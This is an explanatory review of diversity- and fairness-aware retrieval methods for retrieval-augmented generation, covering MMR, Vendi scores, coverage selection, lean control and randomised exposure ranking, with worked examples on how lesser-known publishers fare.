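Developers use diversity-aware retrieval for different reasons. Some want less repetition, so that five copies of one article don't fill the model's input. Others want more viewpoints, such as pages for and against herbicides. Researchers who study fairness want lesser-known sources to get as much exposure as their pages deserve. A list can achieve one of these aims without the others. Articles from five national magazines on five different weed treatments would not repeat each other, but the list would leave out every small site. If the list instead had five nursery blogs that all recommended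 the same moss killer, small sites would get all the exposure but the reader would see only one opinion.

### Penalising repetition

The standard method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998. It fills the list one page at a time. At each step it gives every remaining page a score, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) writes in this form:

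score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a page already chosen

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the method ignores repetition. Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are three pages. Page A has a relevance of 0.90, so it comes first. Page B has a relevance of 0.88 but a similarity of 0.95 to A, while page C has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.30. Their scores for second place are:

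- B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035
- C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

C comes second, although B is more relevant. B would win only with λ above about 0.78.

The MMR formula has no term for the publisher. If A is a national magazine's guide to weedkillers and C is a rival magazine's article on reseeding, the list becomes more varied without including any lesser-known source. MMR can even work against a small site. If B is a nursery's guide that gives much the same advice as A, the nursery loses its place because A scored 0.02 higher and was selected first. MMR helps the nursery only when B is another outlet's copy of A and the nursery's page says something new.

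### Whether less repetition gives better answers

LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, both include MMR but leave it off by default. Researchers disagreed about whether it helps. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, argue that this depends on how much the candidates repeat one another.

Their main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia paragraphs from different articles. For each question, the system chose five passages from about 100 candidates, and a language model answered from those five. The researchers repeated the test after adding copies of passages with the sentences reordered. The table compares results for the original candidates and for the set with the most duplicates.

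| Method | Needed passages found, original | Correct answers, original | Needed passages found, duplicated | Correct answers, duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five closest passages | 78.7% | 50.8% | 52.6% | 41.7% |
| MMR (λ = 0.7) | 72.8% | 47.6% | 74.6% | 47.8% |
| MMR only when needed | 78.7% | 50.8% | 74.3% | 47.8% |

With the original candidates, maximal marginal relevance (MMR) found fewer of the needed passages and gave fewer correct answers. It did much worse when relevance and diversity had equal weight, with 58.6% of the needed passages found and 41.6% of answers correct. When the candidates included many duplicates, MMR was clearly better.

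Answering one question required the articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and George V. The five closest passages were the honours lists for five different years, so the article on George V was missing. MMR with equal weights removed the extra lists but replaced them with pages such as "Edward VII" and "George Champagne", and it also missed George V. The researchers designed a gentler method that penalises a page only if it lies near another page that is closer to the question. This method ranked George V fifth.

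MMR began to help once between 0.12% and 0.30% of candidate pairs were near-duplicates, or only about six to fifteen of the 4,950 pairs among 100 candidates. But half of the added copies came from the passages the question needed, and the researchers describe this design as a stress test. They also tested the more natural repetition that arises when a system cuts documents into overlapping pieces. With 75% overlap, MMR beat simply retrieving the five closest passages by only 1.6 points on HotpotQA (76.6% to 75.0%), but by 11.8 points on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four passages.

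This explains most of the earlier disagreement. According to Brouillette and colleagues, the studies that reported gains had mostly used repetitive candidates, and those that found none had used clean ones. They therefore suggest estimating how many distinct documents the five closest passages amount to, and using MMR only when that number is lower than the number of passages the question needs. The last row of the table shows this rule's results. They took the number of passages each question needs from the datasets' labels, but a search engine would have to estimate it.

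Better relevance ranking helped more than diversity did. When a slower reranker reordered the original HotpotQA candidates, the share of needed passages in the top five rose from 74.8% to 89.6%. The share fell to 84.6% when MMR was applied after the reranker.

Most of these candidates came from Wikipedia, which contains few duplicate articles. News search probably returns many more, because hundreds of outlets may publish the same Reuters report. MMR would remove most of the copies but keep the highest-ranked one, which is probably often on a well-known site. Local papers that run agency stories could lose exposure, and those with their own reporting could gain some.

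### Choosing a whole set

MMR never goes back on an early choice, so some researchers score the set of pages as a whole. One such measure is the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct documents in a set. It resembles the effective number of sources, except that it counts how different the texts are instead of how evenly citations are spread. For two pages with similarity *s*, it is:

Vendi score = exp(−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)), where *p* = (1 + *s*) / 2

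Pages A and B from the earlier example, with a similarity of 0.95, count as 1.12 documents. A and C, with a similarity of 0.30, count as 1.91.

In *Vendi-RAG*, Rezaei and Dieng (2025) combined this score with relevance. Their system starts with a weight of 0.8 on diversity, retrieves documents and writes an answer, which a second model grades. If the grade is too low, the system rewrites the search query, changes the diversity weight and tries again. The table compares it with Adaptive-RAG, the best of the other systems they tested, using GPT-3.5 to write the answers. Exact match requires the same wording as the reference answer, and F1 gives credit for shared words.

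| Dataset | Accuracy | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.0 → 58.4 | 40.4 → 42.2 | 52.6 → 57.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.8 → 61.4 | 46.6 → 47.2 | 60.1 → 58.9 |
| MuSiQue | 29.6 → 30.4 | 21.8 → 24.4 | 32.6 → 32.5 |

Vendi-RAG improved accuracy and exact match on all three datasets but slightly lowered F1 on two of them. The size of the accuracy gains is uncertain because the paper's summary gives 4.2, 4.1 and 1.3 points, while its table implies 11.4, 4.6 and 0.8.

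The test also can't show that diversity caused the gains, because the new system differs from Adaptive-RAG in several ways, including its grading and adjustable weight. Brouillette and colleagues object that document selection was never tested on a fixed set of candidates. When they ran that test with other diversity methods, the gains on clean candidates disappeared.

Other set-based methods differ mainly in how they choose passages. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2026) optimises relevance and diversity across the whole set at once, and reports that step-by-step methods discarded needed evidence too early. In *OptiSet* (2026), a language model reads the candidates and removes irrelevant or repetitive ones. The model in *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) varies how many passages it keeps, aiming for the smallest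 set that is enough for an accurate answer.

Shorter lists may disadvantage lesser-known sources. If one Wikipedia article answers the whole question, the smallest sufficient set contains only that article and leaves out a nursery's page that confirms the answer and adds a practical tip.

### Covering every part of a question

A system can also break a question into sub-questions and choose pages that together answer all of them. *CoverageBench* (2026) explains that this matters for RAG because the language model can't include a fact that retrieval misses. Researchers evaluate coverage by listing the separate facts, or "nuggets", that a complete answer should contain. A common measure, α-nDCG, gives full credit the first time a fact appears in the retrieved results and less for each repetition.

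This approach seems the most promising for a small specialist. Take the question about a lawn full of weeds, and suppose the system estimates how well three pages answer each part of it (the figures are invented):

| Page | Best herbicides | Removal without chemicals | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Magazine 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nursery | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The system picks the first magazine, which has the highest total (1.7). The second magazine would add nothing, because the first already covers every part at least as well. The nursery would add 0.7 on removal without chemicals, so the system picks it next. But a large general site could still leave the nursery with little to add. If a Wikipedia article scored 0.8 on all three parts, the system would pick it first, and the nursery would then add only 0.1.

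Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) built a system along these lines in *Decompose, Estimate, Select* and tested it on TREC RAG 2024, a public benchmark of complex questions. It raised α-nDCG from 0.625 to 0.702 without making the documents less relevant. The score was 0.718 when the system had the true list of facts instead of its own sub-questions, so better sub-questions could have added little.

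However, better coverage in the documents did not always lead to better coverage in the answers. When Tu and colleagues gave the model an ideal set of documents, with substantially higher coverage, its answers contained no more of the facts. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) also found that the choice of answering system changed how many facts the answers included, regardless of retrieval quality. The results were noisy. One answering system included 26% of the facts with one strong retrieval set-up and 60% with another.

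Other researchers have trained a retriever to find documents that answer sub-questions (*Search for Coverage*, 2026) and used a language model to rerank documents for coverage (*LANCER*, 2026). None of these studies measured whether the added documents came from lesser-known publishers.

### Different kinds of source and different opinions

Variety in the type of source seems to help more than variety in wording. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, using invented events so that no model could answer from memory. Their dataset covers each event in news stories, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, company documents and social media posts. They gave four small models one to five documents, each of which was enough for GPT-4o to answer the question.

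With one document, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly. Five copies of that document gave 72.1%, and five paraphrases gave 71.6%. Five documents of different types gave 87.8%. The other models showed the same pattern. The improvement also held for questions whose documents did not contain the answer's exact or nearly exact words, with accuracy rising from 41.7% to 64.7%.

Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of document types, but a simpler explanation is that a model that misses the answer in one document has four more chances to find it. If each document worked independently 72.6% of the time, at least one of five would work 99.8% of the time, so the gain could occur without any benefit from mixing news with blogs. Testing five independently written news stories would help separate the two explanations.

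The result also doesn't contradict Brouillette and colleagues. Every document in this experiment contained the answer, so adding variety never removed the answer from the results. In a real search, a more varied page of results often doesn't answer the question.

The type of document affected accuracy even when the model read only one. The four models together answered 80.4% of questions correctly from an encyclopedia entry and 53.2% from a social media post, although GPT-4o could answer from either. Replacing an encyclopedia entry with a forum post may make answers worse, at least for small models, even when the post contains the right information. Adding the post while keeping the encyclopedia entry should do less harm.

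Text similarity is a poor measure of whether two pages agree. In the ArguAna test, a system must find the best counter-argument to a given argument. In Brouillette and colleagues' single run, plain retrieval scored 38.3 out of 100, and MMR with equal weights scored 0.2. Two opposing arguments about herbicides use many of the same words, so their embeddings are close together, and a method that penalises similarity may remove the page that disagrees.

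A system that wants several viewpoints has to label them. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divided a collection into two groups, such as left-leaning and right-leaning documents, and controlled which group filled each position in the model's input. They found that the lean of the answers roughly followed a weighted sum:

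lean of the answers ≈ *w₁* × lean at position 1 + *w₂* × lean at position 2 + … + *wₖ* × lean at position *k*

The weights differ between models, and some are negative, so a left-leaning document in a position with a negative weight moves the answers to the right. FARO uses the weights to choose the most relevant documents that keep the predicted lean small. The formula predicted new cases well in 17 of 24 settings, and FARO substantially reduced the lean of the answers in most settings.

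Someone could apply the same idea to popular and unpopular publishers, labeling them by traffic ranking. But Zhao and colleagues used questions with no correct answer, where an even split is a reasonable target. An even split between famous and unknown websites would be hard to justify for most questions, because the two groups may not have equally good pages. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a system that refuses every question would have no measurable lean, so the measured lean is meaningless without the share of questions the system answers.

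### Sharing places between equally good pages

Methods that aim for fair exposure start from the fact that a retriever usually returns the same list for the same question. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) gives the example of a question about running shoes for which pages from four companies are equally relevant. If the system passes only two pages to the model, the same two companies appear in every answer and the other two never do.

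Their remedy is to randomise the ranking. The system draws pages one at a time, and better pages have a better chance:

chance of the next place = exp(*sᵃ*) / (sum of exp(*sᵃ*) over the remaining pages)

Here *s* is the page's retrieval score on a scale from 1 to 2, and *a* controls the randomness. When *a* is high, the retriever almost always picks the best-scoring pages, as in ordinary retrieval, and lowering *a* makes its picks vary more.

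The researchers measure fairness by expected exposure, the average number of places a page gets in the model's input over many rankings. They measure inequality by the sum of the squared exposures, much like the HHI. In the shoe example, a fixed list gives the four pages exposures of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the sum is 2. If the pages take turns, each has an exposure of 0.5 and the sum is 1. Relevance doesn't suffer, since every place still goes to a relevant page.

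Kim and Diaz tested this on LaMP, a set of seven tasks in which a model uses a person's past documents to imitate that person's choices or style, for example by writing a journalist's headlines. They combined three retrievers with four language models, drew 100 rankings per question, and passed the top five documents to the model. A document counted as useful if the model did better with that document alone than with no documents.

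They found that fairer rankings often produced answers at least as good as those from the fixed ranking. At the mildest level of randomness, they report that all twelve systems outperformed the fixed ranking on the headline task and eight of twelve did on the task with academic papers. These counts include four ties, and only three of the 24 differences were statistically significant gains. Across all levels except the most random, the published results for the two tasks show ten significant gains and one significant loss in 96 comparisons. This is good evidence that moderate randomness does little harm on these tasks, and weaker evidence that it helps. Near-complete randomness made the answers significantly worse in 21 of 24 comparisons.

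The occasional gains may occur because a random ranking sometimes leaves out a misleading page that a fixed ranking would give the model every time. Kim and Diaz suggest this explanation but did not test it.

Retrieval can also be both fairer in exposure and more accurate without any randomness. Among the five retrieval systems that Chang and colleagues compared, those with a lower Gini for the whole collection always returned more relevant results. Some of the inequality in an older system may therefore come from poor retrieval, in which case a better retriever would reduce it.

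### How much randomness a real search could stand

LaMP is an easy test for randomised rankings. In the headline task, 31% of the documents in the collection were useful, so even a random choice often found a useful one. In a web search, useful pages are a tiny share of the total, so a random choice would rarely find one.

Suppose ten relevant pages have a score of 2, and 1,000 irrelevant ones have a score of 1.5. A nursery's page is nearly as good as the ten, with a score of 1.9. By Kim and Diaz's formula, the results would be:

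| *a* | First place goes to one of the ten relevant pages | Nursery ranks above a given one of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 2 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 5% |
| 8 | practically always | practically never |

No setting in this example works. Those random enough to give the nursery a fair share also fill the list with irrelevant pages, while the ones that keep irrelevant pages out leave the nursery below its rivals. An engine would have to choose a shortlist of good pages first and randomise only within it. This is possible, but popularity bias may already affect whether the nursery gets onto the shortlist.

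### When the scores are already biased

Randomised ranking shares exposure among pages with similar scores but doesn't correct those scores. If a retriever has learned to score the kind of page that famous sites publish higher, it will score the nursery's equally good page lower, and randomising the ranking will preserve that bias.

Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, found a similar result in a small study from Redmond High School. The collection held 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from 48 fields, half about women. GPT-4o-mini used five retrieved biographies to answer questions such as who the role models in a field are. Tikoo ran 80 trials for each of four ranking methods.

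| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Answers that matched the retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Kim and Diaz's random ranking | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Best pages from each group, aiming for half women | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random ranking that corrects towards half women | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Random ranking did not raise women's share of exposure because it followed the retriever's scores. Only the methods that used gender labels raised it. Simply picking the best pages from each group more than doubled women's exposure with no downside, but left it well short of half. The last method reached half, but the share of answers that matched the retrieved pages fell sharply.

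Tikoo attributes this fall to less relevant pages, but the measure only checks whether the people in the answer appear in the retrieved pages, not how relevant those pages are to the question. The study covers gender in one encyclopedia, used one small model and doesn't directly address little-known publishers. The same reasoning applies to them, though, because a method that ignores who published a page can't correct a bias in the scores that favours certain publishers.

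More exposure for a group of documents also doesn't reliably lead to better answers about that group. Dehghan and McDonald compared how often documents from each popularity group reached the model with the accuracy of answers about that group. Across their fairness categories and subjects, the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They suggest that the negative correlations arise because the groups the model knows least about have the most room to improve, even with little exposure. Each correlation is based on only four groups, so some may be due to chance.

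### What the model does with a fairer list

Fair retrieval doesn't guarantee fair citations, because the model still chooses which retrieved pages to cite. Kim and Diaz estimated which retrieved documents the answers had used. More equal exposure usually led to more equal use, but the models used fewer documents overall. When many of the documents were only slightly useful, the models relied on a few good ones, so use was less equal than exposure.

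In that case, the models were choosing by usefulness, which is what a reader would want. But a preference for familiar websites could skew citations even when retrieval is balanced. Suppose an engine gave known and unknown websites the same number of places at the same ranks, and the model cited 20% of the known ones. If known websites had 1.60 times the odds of a citation, as Chen and Koudas found for ChatGPT's model, the model would cite 13.5% of the unknown ones, and known websites would still get 60% of the citations. Mixing several models wouldn't solve this if they share the same preferences.

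Brands probably face a bigger obstacle, because models can name them without any source. Web search hardly changed popular brands' lead, so Monaco and colleagues conclude that engines may penalise names unfamiliar from training. If so, rearranging the search results will have a limited effect. They suggest that developers test for the problem before release by swapping brand identities and checking whether the rankings change, which would cost less than most audits.

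### Weak sources gain too

Any method that shifts places in the results from famous sites to others will give some of them to worse sources. Kim and Diaz warn that where content providers are paid for contributing to answers, fairer rankings could lead to payments for irrelevant pages.

Diversity-aware retrieval would probably return more AI-written pages as well. By the more cautious estimate in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, about 5% of pages from the 25 most-cited sites were AI-written, compared with 17% of pages from other sites. If those 25 sites held all five places in a list and a diversity rule gave two of them to other sites, the expected number of AI-written pages would roughly double, from 0.25 to 0.49. A quality check before the rule applies would catch only some of them.

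Diversity can also add noise. Brouillette and colleagues cite research showing that the passages that harm answers most are related to the question but don't contain the answer. MMR tends to bring in such passages when it selects pages other than the closest matches. This could be serious for an obscure subject, because there may be only one good page, and the other pages are about better-known subjects with similar names.

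### Quotas, and who could apply them

A company can also require a minimum share for a group. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) describes a LinkedIn system that reorders the candidates recruiters see in search results to enforce minimum levels of representation. Its developers reported in 2019 that fairness and usefulness can coexist in a working product. This is a useful precedent, but a company that ranks people can group them by their profiles, while an engine would first have to decide which publishers count as lesser-known.

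A quota based on traffic would include spam sites as well as specialist journals, and a large owner could qualify by splitting its articles among many small websites. A quota based on ownership would prevent such splitting, but Carragher and Carley could identify the owners of only 28.8% of news sites.

Limiting each site to one place per answer would be easier than controlling exposure across answers, but it wouldn't stop the same five famous sites from filling the five places in every answer. Each answer would look varied, while the effective number of sources across all answers would still be five. A rule about exposure has to count across many answers and users, as Kim and Diaz's measure does.

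Developers who run their own RAG system can add diversity-aware retrieval because they control the collection and the ranking. Outsiders can't change how ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews rank pages. They can rerank results from an API, but a fix that works there may not work in the public interface, and Alipour and colleagues call on companies to make their APIs and public interfaces match. The researchers' exposure figures also assume that readers give equal attention to every citation, because only the companies have records of what people read.
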